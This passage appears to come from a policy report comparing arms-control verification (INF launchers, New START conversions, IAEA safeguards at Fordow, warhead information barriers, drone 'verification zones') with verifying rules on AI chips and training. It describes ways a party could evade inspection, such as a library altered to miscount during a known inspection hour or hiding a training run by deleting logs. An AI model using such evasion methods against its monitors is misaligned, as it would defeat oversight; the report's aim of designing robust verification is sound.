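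Russia's foreign ministry called this a grave violation, because a launcher like the ships' Mk-41 could fire Tomahawks from land. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, repeated in November 2018 that the launchers could fire Tomahawks in combat, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

The United States replied that the SM-3 was exempt as an interceptor and that the system also lacked "the software, fire control hardware, support equipment, and other infrastructure" for offensive missiles, as quoted in Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*. Fire control hardware prepares a missile for launch and gives it its target. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, conceded that the system might look much like the one on a cruiser, but said nobody had ever tested it with a Tomahawk.

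The exemption for interceptors does not fully answer Russia's complaint, because it covers the missile and the complaint was about the launcher. The United States still had the better legal argument about the launcher at this stage. The Mk-41 had fired Tomahawks only from ships, so the rules about past launches did not apply. Washington also maintained that the land-based launchers differed from the ships' version, the Arms Control Association reported. Russia could point to the treaty's definition, which covers any fixed launcher "for launching" a ground-launched cruise missile, whether or not it has ever done so, but the United States could answer that these launchers were for interceptors.

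Russia's practical worry was more reasonable than its legal claim. The American statements describe what the sites lacked, but the risk to Russia depended on how long the missing parts would take to add. Technicians could load software within hours. Installing fire control hardware would presumably take longer, so the American claim is stronger than it would be if only software were missing. Neither side appears to have published a time estimate.

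The treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States withdrew over a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729. On 18 August the Pentagon fired a cruise missile from San Nicolas Island, off California, and it hit its target after flying more than 500 kilometres. The official announcement, DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019), mentions only a "ground mobile launcher". Willett, in *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF*, identifies the missile as a Tomahawk and the launcher as a Mk-41. Vladimir Putin told his ministries to analyse the threat and prepare a reciprocal response. According to Reif and Bugos's *Russia, China Criticize U.S. Missile Test* (2019), he named the Mk-41.

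The test proved that a Mk-41 on land can fire a Tomahawk if it has the right equipment, but it used a different, mobile launcher, so it did not prove that the launchers in Romania had that equipment. If the treaty had still been in force, the launch would have brought every launcher of the same type under the ban. The exemption for tests would not have applied, because it required a fixed launcher. The United States could still have argued that the Aegis Ashore launchers were a separate type, and the treaty's definitions would not have settled the question.

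### Looking for missiles instead of software

In October 2020 Putin suggested mutual inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. The other side could check that Russia had not deployed the 9M729 in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russia would confirm that the Aegis Ashore launchers could not fire offensive missiles. Russia's obligation would have been much easier to verify, because inspectors in Kaliningrad would only have had to look for a missile.

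The United States made a narrower offer in early 2022, in a confidential document that the Spanish newspaper El País published. It was willing to discuss "a transparency mechanism to confirm the absences of Tomahawk cruise missiles" at the two sites (WISH-TV, *Leaked text suggests possible US-Russia missile arrangement*). In return, Russia would have to offer similar access to two missile bases chosen by the United States. The Washington Times (2022) reported on 2 February that the Pentagon's spokesman appeared to confirm that the document was genuine. PISM, a Polish research institute, expected the mechanism to consist of inspections, which Romania and Poland would have to accept (*The U.S. and NATO Deliver Written Responses to Russia's Security Demands*). Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine later in February, and the inspections never took place.

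The offer covered missiles but not software, which made it much more workable. A Tomahawk is about six metres long, and each site has 24 launch tubes. Inspectors could ask the crew to open every tube and every storage building large enough for a missile. Mk-41 missiles sit in closed canisters, so inspectors would also need to see inside those. Under the INF Treaty, which dealt with a similar difficulty for some ballistic missiles, a launch canister counted as a complete missile unless its owner proved otherwise "to the satisfaction of the other Party".

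Launch software could be on any computer or disk at the site. To show that it was absent, the United States would have had to let Russian inspectors search all of them and see the programs that track and intercept incoming missiles. Russia could have used that knowledge to defeat the defence. Even if the inspectors found nothing, someone could have brought the software in on a disk as soon as they left. Bringing in missiles, by contrast, takes heavy transport and loading equipment, which intelligence agencies might notice.

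Hashes and functional tests would have had the same weaknesses for these launchers as for AI hardware. Inspectors could not have learned from a matching hash whether the site's program could already launch a Tomahawk. A successful test launch would have violated the treaty while it was in force, and a failed one would have been weak evidence that the site could not launch the missile.

Counting missiles, however, would show only whether Tomahawks were present on the day of the inspection. They are standard equipment on American warships, so the United States could have moved some to Romania afterward. The offer could have reassured Russia that the sites were not ready to attack it that day, but it would not have met Putin's 2020 request, which was about what the launchers could ever do.

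### Submarine tubes and bombers under New START

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It also limited each to 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A country could reduce its total by eliminating a weapon or converting it so it could no longer perform its nuclear role.

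The two methods differ greatly in how much physical damage they require. The table follows the treaty's official article-by-article analysis, available from the International Panel on Fissile Materials as *New START ABA*.

| Action | What the owner does | How the other side can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminating a heavy bomber | Cuts off a wing or the tail, or cuts the body in two, away from any assembly joint | The pieces stay visible to satellites for 60 days |
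| Converting a heavy bomber | Makes it incapable of using nuclear weapons, for example by altering the attachments for weapon pylons | The bomber stays on the ground at a viewing site, open to inspection for 30 days |
| Eliminating a solid-fuel missile by burning out the fuel | Also cuts the first-stage motor case in two or makes a hole at least a metre wide in it | Satellites, and inspection for 30 days |
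| Converting a submarine's launch tube | Makes it incapable of launching a ballistic missile | The submarine is at a base, open to inspection for 30 days |

The U.S. Navy disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident II missile submarines, for a total of 56. It removed the gas generators, which push the missile out of the tube, and bolted the covers shut, according to *New START controversies* (2018), a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces. The U.S. State Department listed 280 submarine launchers in March 2019, which is 20 for each boat.

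The United States also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. This figure and the 56 tubes come from Russia's foreign ministry, as TASS reported in February 2018. Ryabkov later said the United States had given the same numbers, according to MPR News' *Russian official* (2019).

There seems to be no detailed public description of the bomber conversions. The post suggests that the main change is to a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to equipment inside the aircraft. It adds that inspectors would find it harder to verify that the equipment itself was gone.

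When a country first converted a weapon of a given type, it had to hold an exhibition to show inspectors the procedure and the features that distinguished the converted version. Inspectors could examine later conversions during the 30-day inspection periods. At a submarine base, an inspector could confirm that a tube had no gas generator and that its cover was bolted, but could not tell from this how quickly the navy could reverse the conversion.

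### Why Russia called the conversions reversible

Russia said in February 2018 that it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers could no longer perform their former role. Its concerns had already led to a demonstration of the procedures, according to *New START reductions completed* (2018), but the demonstration evidently did not satisfy Russia. In 2017, the two governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement, but they did not issue one.

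The United States does not seem to have denied that it could reverse the submarine conversions. It argued that the treaty did not require irreversible changes, and that Russia could use its inspection rights to check the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted.

*New START controversies* at first sided with Russia and suggested that the navy pour concrete into the tubes or do something similar. The post softened this position after a reader pointed to the list of permitted procedures. A country could make the tube too short or too narrow for even its smallest submarine missile, or it could choose another listed procedure, such as removing the gas generator. It could also devise its own procedure and start using it without waiting for the other side to agree, but it had to demonstrate the procedure on request.

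According to the same post, the rules were loose partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under the earlier START treaty. Many of New START's rules were looser than START's, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes the newer treaty's verification system as "less costly and complex." Cheap conversions are usually cheap to reverse too, so Russia was objecting in part to the results of a compromise it had wanted.

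The disagreement affected whether the United States was within the limit. In March 2019 it declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers; including the 56 tubes and 41 bombers would have raised the total to 897. The effect on warheads can only be estimated. The Federation of American Scientists thought one submarine probably carried 88 warheads on 20 missiles, an average of 4.4. At that rate, 56 more missiles would carry about 246 warheads, or 16 per cent of the limit on deployed warheads.

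Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration*, 2026). The American argument had depended on Russia's continuing right to inspect. Russia can no longer use the treaty to check whether the covers are still bolted, and the United States is no longer obliged under it to keep them bolted. A reversible change could have been good enough for a treaty that both sides expected to renew, but it offers little protection after the treaty expires, and filling the tubes with concrete would have protected Russia for longer.

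Russia also complained about four American training silos, which were replicas of the silos that hold land-based missiles. The treaty counted a training launcher only if it was "full-scale", and the United States argued that these were not, since they could not launch a missile. *New START controversies* largely accepts the American reading, but points out that the United States had declared the same silos under START and should probably show what justified the change. A visit would settle the matter, and the air force had already offered a public tour of one silo.

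### Visible differences under SALT II

The SALT II treaty of 1979 used a stricter test for aircraft. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

SALT II limited heavy bombers, but a country might also use the same airframe as a tanker or a patrol aircraft. Under a statement attached to the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, every aircraft of a heavy bomber type counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences". These had to indicate that the aircraft could not perform a heavy bomber's mission.

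Suppose a country turned some bombers into tankers. Satellites could see a new paint colour, but the aircraft could still drop bombs. Removing the bomb-release software would affect their function, but satellites could not see the change. Building the tankers without bomb bay doors would meet both conditions. That change would also be slow to reverse, because workers would have to rebuild part of the aircraft, although the wording does not require the change to be permanent.

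The B-52H conversions look weak by this standard. If the main change was to a socket inside the aircraft, no satellite could confirm it. New START accepted such changes because it allowed on-site inspections, which SALT II did not.

SALT II also counted some missiles by type, as the INF Treaty later did with launchers. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by The American Presidency Project, counted every air-launched ballistic missile of a given type as carrying several independently aimed warheads if a country had flight-tested that type with them. This removed the need to look inside each missile, but it overcounted any that carried a single warhead.

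### Which of these rules could work for AI chips

These treaties and proposals mostly avoid verifying software by counting every item of a type at its greatest known capability, requiring a physical difference that the other side can see, or checking for a companion item such as a missile. Each method has a counterpart for AI hardware, but some counterparts would work much better than others.

Counting by type transfers best to AI chips. In the earlier example, a maker sells a chip with a total processing performance of 6,000 locked at 4,500. Under a rule like the INF Treaty's, every chip of that design would count as 6,000 as soon as anyone had run one unlocked, so inspectors would not need to examine the lock on each chip. Under the same rule, every RTX 3060 would have counted as a full-speed mining card after NVIDIA released driver 470.05, whichever driver its owner had installed.

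The INF rule relied on observing tests, so it would need one change to work for chips. Other countries can often detect a missile's flight from far away, but an operator can unlock a chip in a closed room. A chip treaty should therefore count the maximum performance that a chip's design allows, even if nobody has observed a chip reaching it. The drawback is that locked chips would count at full performance even if the buyer kept them locked. For a slower product to count as slower, the manufacturer would have to make a separate chip, which costs more than a software lock.

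Counting by type is also too blunt for rules about use, because the same GPUs can train models and answer queries. Counting them all as training chips would turn the rule into a limit on the number of chips, and that limit would restrict a company that only ran a chatbot as much as one training a dangerous model.

It is harder to make a visible difference on the chip itself. A missing circuit is about as permanent as a missing bomb bay door, but it is too small to see and sits under an opaque package. Inspectors could take apart a few randomly chosen chips, but this would destroy them. An "inference only" label, like a different coat of paint on a bomber, would not change what the hardware can do.

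The rule works better for a whole data centre. If an operator adopted Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 chips, inspectors could see that each group had only a slow cable to the outside. Servers built without sockets for faster network cables would be better still, because an operator can add a cable to an existing socket in minutes. But unlike the tanker's missing bomb bay doors, this difference could lose its effect without any physical change if better training methods needed less communication.

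Finding a companion item is the hardest of the three. It would have to be physical, necessary for the forbidden use, absent from permitted use and difficult to bring in quickly. A Tomahawk missile met these conditions fairly well at Aegis Ashore, and nuclear inspectors track uranium as well as the machines that enrich it. Fast network switches are the nearest equivalent for training, but large models spread over several servers also need them to answer queries. Extra power and cooling equipment has the same problem. A chatbot cluster may lack only the training program and the data, and an operator can copy both onto it overnight.

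## Enrichment equipment rearranged between inspections

Some proposals for governing AI borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. One that Ansari reviews would create an international AI agency on the same model. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors found that Iran had altered the piping at its underground Fordow plant, changing how the plant enriched uranium without adding any centrifuges. Although this was not a software change, it was also one that counting the machines would not have revealed.

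### How connected centrifuges enrich uranium

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas, so that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall and the gas near the centre becomes richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas only slightly, engineers pipe many of them together in a cascade. Each stage sends its richer gas forward to the next stage and its poorer gas back to an earlier one. Putting more machines side by side in a stage lets the cascade process more gas, while adding stages raises the enrichment. An operator who connects the output of one cascade to the input of another can therefore use the same machines to produce a smaller amount of more highly enriched uranium.

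The last steps in enriching uranium to weapons grade, about 90 per cent uranium-235, are the shortest. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. If a plant lost none of it, it would have to remove 860 kilograms of other uranium to reach 5 per cent, another 128 kilograms to reach 60 per cent, and only 4 kilograms more to reach 90 per cent.

### What Iran declared and what the inspectors found

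A state must give the IAEA a design information questionnaire for each nuclear plant, describing the equipment and how the state will operate it. Iran updated the questionnaire for Fordow in November 2022, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a report to its board dated 1 February 2023. Two cascades, each with 166 advanced IR-6 centrifuges, had previously worked separately. Iran declared that they could now also be connected to enrich uranium from 5 per cent to as much as 60 per cent. Inspectors confirmed this arrangement on 22 November.

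On 21 January 2023 inspectors arrived without advance notice and found that Iran had connected the two cascades "in a way that was substantially different" from its declaration. The feed was still 5 per cent and the declared product still 60 per cent. Iran then told the agency that it had made the switch on 16 January, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day.

Footnotes in the IAEA's report of 28 February, which has the same title, add that one cascade had modified sub-headers, pipes that made its arrangement easier to change. The 60 per cent product came from the other cascade before the switch and from the modified one afterwards. An inspector who checked only the declared feed and product would have missed the change.

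The agency wrote to Iran on 23 January that not declaring the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the treaty that gives inspectors their rights. Two days later Iran supplied an updated questionnaire and inspectors examined the plant. Later reports mention only an update of 25 February, so there may have been two updates.

Iran denied any breach, and its Foreign Ministry said that the November questionnaire already covered every mode of enrichment. A spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation said that an inspector had reported the change by mistake and had since realised his error, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran says UN watchdog inspector made centrifuge report error*. In a formal reply that the IAEA circulated, Iran also accused the agency of leaking confidential information to the media.

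The claim that the inspector withdrew his finding is hard to believe, because the agency repeated the finding in later reports. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated 4 March 2023, the director general called the change significant and contrary to Iran's obligations. Outsiders cannot settle the argument about the questionnaire because it isn't public.

### Particles enriched to 83.7 per cent

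The day after the discovery, inspectors took environmental samples at the plant's product sampling point. Enrichment equipment releases microscopic uranium particles, which inspectors usually collect by wiping surfaces with cloth. A laboratory can then measure the enrichment of individual particles. Some particles from Fordow contained up to 83.7 per cent uranium-235, far above the declared 60 per cent.

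Iran replied that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred" when it started 60 per cent production in November 2022 or while it replaced a feed cylinder. On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November and found that its contents were enriched to no more than 60 per cent. This makes it unlikely that Iran had been filling that cylinder with uranium at 83.7 per cent, but a brief spike remains possible because a cylinder mixes everything that enters it.

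After several meetings and a review of Iran's operating data, the agency wrote on 30 March that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation. The IAEA's report of 31 May, which has the same title, adds that it had no further questions at that stage and had found no sign that Iran was collecting uranium above 60 per cent. These statements do not confirm Iran's explanation. The agency could confirm that no material was missing only after evaluating its yearly inventory check, which it had not yet finished. Its reports also do not establish that the new piping caused the particles, because Iran's account allows for the particles to date from two months earlier.

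### How safeguards detect a change in operation

The duty to report changes in advance gives the agency time to adjust its inspections. Inspectors also visit plants to compare the equipment with the declared design. Other measures track the uranium instead of the equipment.

| Measure | What it can reveal | Use in Iran around that time | Nearest equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design declarations and verification visits | Equipment or connections that differ from the declaration | Gave inspectors the baseline that exposed the new piping | Comparing a cluster with its declared configuration |
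| Material accounting | Missing uranium | Yearly inventory check at Fordow in April and May 2023 | Accounting for chip-hours, with much larger errors |
| Environmental samples | Undeclared enrichment, even after it has stopped | Found the 83.7 per cent particles | None |
| Seals and cameras | Removal of stored material or entry to a closed area | Guarded most of Iran's 60 per cent uranium, at another site | Seals on racks and cameras in the building |
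| On-line enrichment monitor | The enrichment of gas as it flows through a pipe | One at Natanz, a different plant, until June 2022 | A current sensor on a GPU's power cable |

Material accounting works like a bank statement:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result should be close to zero, within measurement error. Iran estimated that the Fordow plant took in 775.0 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to up to 5 per cent between 12 February and 12 May 2023. By the same estimates, the plant produced 22.9 kilograms at up to 60 per cent, 53.6 at up to 20 per cent and 697.9 at up to 2 per cent, and another 0.7 remained in the process without further enrichment. These amounts add up to 775.1 kilograms, 0.1 more than the plant took in.

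An operator could invent figures that balance, so inspectors make their own measurements. By their count, Fordow produced 23.6 kilograms of the most enriched gas over almost the same period.

### Twenty-five kilograms and one month

The agency sets its inspection schedule partly by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235), this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The timeliness goal is the period within which the agency aims to detect the diversion of that much material. It is one month for highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, because the agency estimates that a state could turn it into bomb parts within weeks. For uranium below 20 per cent, the figures are 75 kilograms of uranium-235 and one year, because a state would have to enrich it further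 first.

A plant with at least one significant quantity of fresh highly enriched uranium normally needs a check every month. At Fordow, the monthly check fell on 22 January, the day after the unannounced inspection. Under monthly checks alone, a change made on 23 January could have gone unseen for weeks. The gap was only five days because the agency had already increased its inspections after Iran began 60 per cent enrichment there. In March, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors would visit "almost every other day", according to Iran International.

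Five days was short compared with the time Fordow needed to make a significant quantity of uranium-235, which is 25 kilograms. The plant took 90 days to produce the 23.6 kilograms of gas, which contained about 9.6 kilograms of uranium-235. At that rate, it would have needed about 235 days to make 25 kilograms, and in five days it would have made about half a kilogram.

This calculation assumes that Iran used only 5 per cent feed. In February 2023 Iran already had 87.5 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, or about two significant quantities, and could have reached weapons grade much sooner by feeding that into the cascades. But 69.55 kilograms of it was in a store that the agency kept under surveillance, so Iran would have risked discovery by moving it.

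### Inspections in Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Grossi told the IAEA's board in November 2026 that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the war that began on 28 February 2026 brought more strikes on nuclear facilities.

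The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). That is about ten and a half significant quantities. The agency does not know how much remains or where it is. It also lacks basic design information about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to go there the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit, and the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location.

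The agency's board voted in September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Iran's ambassador blamed the attacks for the agency's loss of knowledge (Mehr News Agency, *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The agency's goal was to detect a diversion within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check the stock for about 17 months. The missing stock is not evidence of diversion.

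### Uranium and computation

Uranium that enters a plant must either leave or still be there, so a secret withdrawal leaves a gap in the accounts. Secret computation leaves no such gap, because a GPU that trained a forbidden model overnight looks the same in the morning as one that sat idle. The operator can hide the model on a disk and delete the logs, and even workload records that the operator cannot alter later may omit the job.

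Ansari likens tamper evidence for AI hardware to the IAEA's methods. The comparison works for seals and enclosures, which show damage in both fields. It is less convincing for software, because replacing a driver doesn't leave particles for inspectors to detect, as enriching uranium does.

The agency's monitoring of centrifuge production in Iran is a closer precedent. It had monitored the manufacture of centrifuge parts with cameras, which it removed at Iran's request in June 2022. It reported in 2023 that it could not restore its knowledge of how many parts Iran had made, even if Iran resumed full cooperation. It would have to establish a new baseline, and could not rule out that production had been significantly higher than it had observed. A verifier that stopped measuring a data centre would have the same problem.

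Unannounced visits are also much less useful for catching software changes. At Fordow the agency could inspect within two hours of giving notice. Its reports do not include how long Iran took to rearrange the cascades, so it is unclear whether Iran could have restored the declared connections in two hours. An administrator could restore a network setting or an approved driver in less time than that. For AI hardware, the verifier would need continuous measurement, or signed reports due in less time than a restart takes.

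The duty to declare changes in advance carries over to AI better. The undeclared difference was itself the breach, so the agency did not have to prove that Iran wanted weapons-grade uranium, or even that the new piping was more dangerous. An AI agreement could require operators to declare their firmware, settings and network layout, but it would have to exempt routine patches, or inspectors would receive more notices than they could handle. Inspectors could also list features that make a quick change easy, such as an unused cable between two clusters, just as the agency listed the modified sub-headers.

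The agency's method of setting deadlines also works for AI, because it depends on how long a violation takes to become serious rather than on how long the switch takes. If the significant quantity for AI were a training run of 10^25 operations, the earlier cluster of 1,000 H200s would need 292 days to reach it, but 100,000 would need only about three. A monthly check that could reliably detect training would be frequent enough for the smaller cluster but far too infrequent for the larger. The AI threshold would also need regular revision as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes much more slowly.

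Inspectors would also find it harder to recover from a long loss of access to AI chips than to uranium. If they return to Iran's bombed sites, they can measure whatever uranium they find and compare it with the 440.9 kilograms. If they returned to a cluster of 1,000 H200s after 17 months, they could count the chips, but the cluster would have had time for nearly two runs of 10^25 operations, and the chips themselves would hold no trace of those runs.

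## Software that both sides must trust: warhead detectors and autonomous weapons

Under a treaty requiring countries to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that an object in a sealed container is a warhead. The plutonium and enriched uranium in a warhead emit gamma rays and neutrons, and a detector can record their energies as a spectrum. But a detailed spectrum also reveals what the warhead contains and how its parts are arranged. The country that owns the warhead, called the host, will not show that to foreign inspectors.

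### A detector that answers yes or no

Since about 1990, researchers have tried to solve this with information barriers, which are computers attached to the detector that process the secret measurement and display only a pass or a fail, often as a green or red light. The host fears that the device will leak the spectrum, perhaps through a hidden transmitter or during a breakdown. The inspector fears that the host has built in a switch that turns on the green light for a fake warhead.

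Some barriers check attributes, which are agreed properties such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a reference warhead that inspectors might pick at random from a deployed missile. Templates work with cheaper detectors and take minutes instead of hours, but the template is itself secret and somebody has to store it. The parties must fix attribute thresholds in advance, because each yes-or-no answer reveals a little more about the object. Ten answers at well-chosen thresholds would narrow an unknown mass to about a thousandth of its original range.

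*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that a barrier shifts the problem from the warhead to the barrier. It proposes a method that doesn't require authenticating digital hardware.

### Who handles the detector last

Certification is the host's check that the device is safe and leaks nothing, while authentication is the inspector's check that the result is genuine. According to *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, the inspector must be sure that the equipment matches its design, works as designed and has no hidden features that would let a false item pass.

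Each check is fairly easy on its own, but each side wants to be the last to handle the device. The host cannot rule out that the inspector added a transmitter if the inspector has it last, and the inspector cannot rule out that the host added a switch if the host does. After the measurement, the device may also contain secrets, so the host may refuse to give it back.

Under New START, the host had the advantage. Inspectors who brought their own neutron counters had to send them 30 days ahead, and the host could examine them for eight hours and stored them between visits (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*). The inspectors mostly checked that the counters reacted to a test source and did little or nothing to check the software. The counters served mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

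In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose a sequence that gives both sides what they need:

1. Both sides design the device together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for use and at least one other to take home. The rest stay under joint seal as spares.
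4. The inspector takes the home copy apart and compares it with the design.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for use.
6. They use it for the inspection.

Suppose there are ten copies and the host has secretly altered five. The chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and takes home a clean one is 28 per cent (5/10 × 5/9). If the inspector takes three copies home, the chance that all three are clean while an altered one is in use falls to about 6 per cent. These figures hold only if the inspector recognises any alteration when examining a copy. They also exclude a backdoor in the design itself, which would be in every copy and could be prevented only by the joint design work.

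An earlier Los Alamos paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, warns that random selection is not a complete solution. The copy an inspector takes home is evidence about the copy in use only if neither changes after the selection, and the copy in use may be in a host building far from any border. The paper also argues that size has become a bigger concern than complexity. An inspector who takes a small module to a home laboratory has enough time to reverse-engineer it completely, even if it is complicated.

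### The UK–Norway trials

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007, and each built a prototype from ordinary commercial parts. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a device that showed a green or red light and then deleted its data. Before use, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module and could then examine the one removed. After use, the inspector could examine every module except the data-processing module, the one an inspector would most want to see.

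The two countries tried the prototypes in June 2009 at a mock weapons plant in Norway. Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a bomb, Britain played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times over several days and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that they had followed the same object throughout.

However, the host supplied the equipment, and the players only pretended to certify and authenticate it. The exercise showed that the procedure was workable but did not test whether a host could rig the device. The inspectors also had no way to confirm that the object was the declared bomb, since a barrier that tests for cobalt will pass anything with enough cobalt in it. The two governments call this the "initialization problem".

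An exercise in Britain in December 2010 went less smoothly. Norwegian inspectors learned so little about the building and the containers that they could not judge how a host might fool the detector, and they never settled on a plan for using it.

The developers then adapted the barrier to real plutonium, for which it checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold that indicates weapons-grade material. They tested it on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) does not give the error rates and stresses that the device is a research tool.

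The developers also wrote the software in two languages to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. One version is in Ada, which people can read fairly easily, but the inspector must then trust the compiler. The other is in assembly code, which corresponds closely to the machine's instructions but is more tedious to follow. The 2015 paper does not state which version is easier to authenticate.

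### A detector built on a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, take simplicity much further. They built a template barrier from an Apple IIe, an early-1980s home computer whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s.

They give two reasons for choosing such an old chip. It has only 4,237 transistors, which leaves little room for a hidden function and little power to run one. Its designers are also unlikely to have planted a backdoor for cheating in warhead inspections that nobody had yet planned. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip, reconstructed its full circuit diagram and built a working replica from individual transistors. The detector's program takes up about 4,000 bytes, so one person could read all of it.

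The device records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection. It sorts them by energy into 12 groups and compares these with the template:

χ² = the sum over all 12 groups of (measured count − template count)² ÷ template count

A small total means a close match. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100, but this figure is arbitrary, and the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate their own. The valid object was a cobalt source, and the invalid one was the same source with a little radioactive caesium added. The test clearly separated the two over 150 runs on each. The valid runs appear to be the same ones that produced the template, which makes the test slightly easier than a real inspection. The spectra were about as good as those from a modern detector.

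Small laboratory sources are much simpler than warheads. Real warheads of one type differ in age and manufacture, and a limit loose enough to accept them all might also accept a good fake.

The chip may also not be what it appears to be, since a host could put a modern chip with far more transistors in an old 6502 package. Kütt and Glaser plan to look into X-ray microscopy, which could be used to compare a chip with the known circuit, and into ways of proving a chip's age. They also had to add two new circuit boards to the old hardware, one of them with a bought-in high-voltage module. The program loads from a floppy disk, which is easy to swap. They are considering punched cards, which would make the software easier to inspect.

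### Alterations outside the program

Vavrek and colleagues tested a detector with a modern computer and showed how a host could cheat without changing the inspected program. In their scenario, the host knows that the inspection will take place on a Friday between two and three o'clock. It alters a standard software library that the program calls, so that the computer counts a random tenth of the gamma rays twice during that hour. The host then presents a warhead with a tenth of its nuclear material removed. After ten such inspections, it has kept enough material for another warhead. A hash of the measuring program would still match, because the change is in the library.

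The proposed defence is to test the whole system with secret random settings. Before handing the detector over, the inspector varies the voltage, the clock and other settings and records the results. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and looks for differences larger than chance would explain. Setting the clock to that Friday afternoon, for example, would trigger the double counting. In the experiments, this method detected two kinds of tampering.

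It should also catch some tricks like Volkswagen's, because the inspector imitates the conditions of a real measurement. But a host could choose a trigger that random settings are unlikely to hit, such as a long sequence of particular voltages. The host must also be unable to undo its changes before returning the detector. Vavrek and colleagues still call authentication an open problem.

### Keeping AI away from a drone's weapons

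The parties can design the warhead detector from scratch. Mittelsteadt's brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concerns machines built for purposes other than inspection, such as military drones. An inspector might need to confirm that AI cannot fire a drone's weapons without a human decision. Reading all of the drone's software would expose military secrets, and some of the software may be AI code that nobody can interpret.

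Mittelsteadt suggests inspecting only the parts of a system that control its weapons. A drone, for example, has subsystems for functions such as navigation, fuel, communications and weapons. The parties would designate the weapons subsystem as a "verification zone", open to inspectors. Everything secret would go into "quarantine zones", where inspectors would simply assume that there is AI. Inspectors would then trace where the weapons subsystem gets its commands. The drone passes if all of them come from a human operator through parts that the inspectors have examined, and fails if any can come from a quarantine zone.

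The two zones can be separated physically, with no wire between them, or by a "checkpoint", a short program that blocks commands from unapproved sources. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but not an order to fire. Inspectors would have to read only the checkpoint and the weapons code, so the owner could update the navigation software every week without another inspection.

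The checkpoint gives inspectors less assurance than a missing wire. Mittelsteadt expects states to keep the operating system secret, and he would accept it as a black box. But an operating system normally controls the programs that run on it, so a secret one could change the checkpoint after the inspection or bypass it. The checkpoint would need its own processor to prevent this. Inspectors also cannot tell from a command's source how much thought went into it. An operator who approves every target an AI suggests without studying it would still satisfy the rule.

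The brief admits that most existing systems would need a redesign because their parts are too closely connected to separate. Checkpoints might slow the systems down, and greater openness could help hackers.

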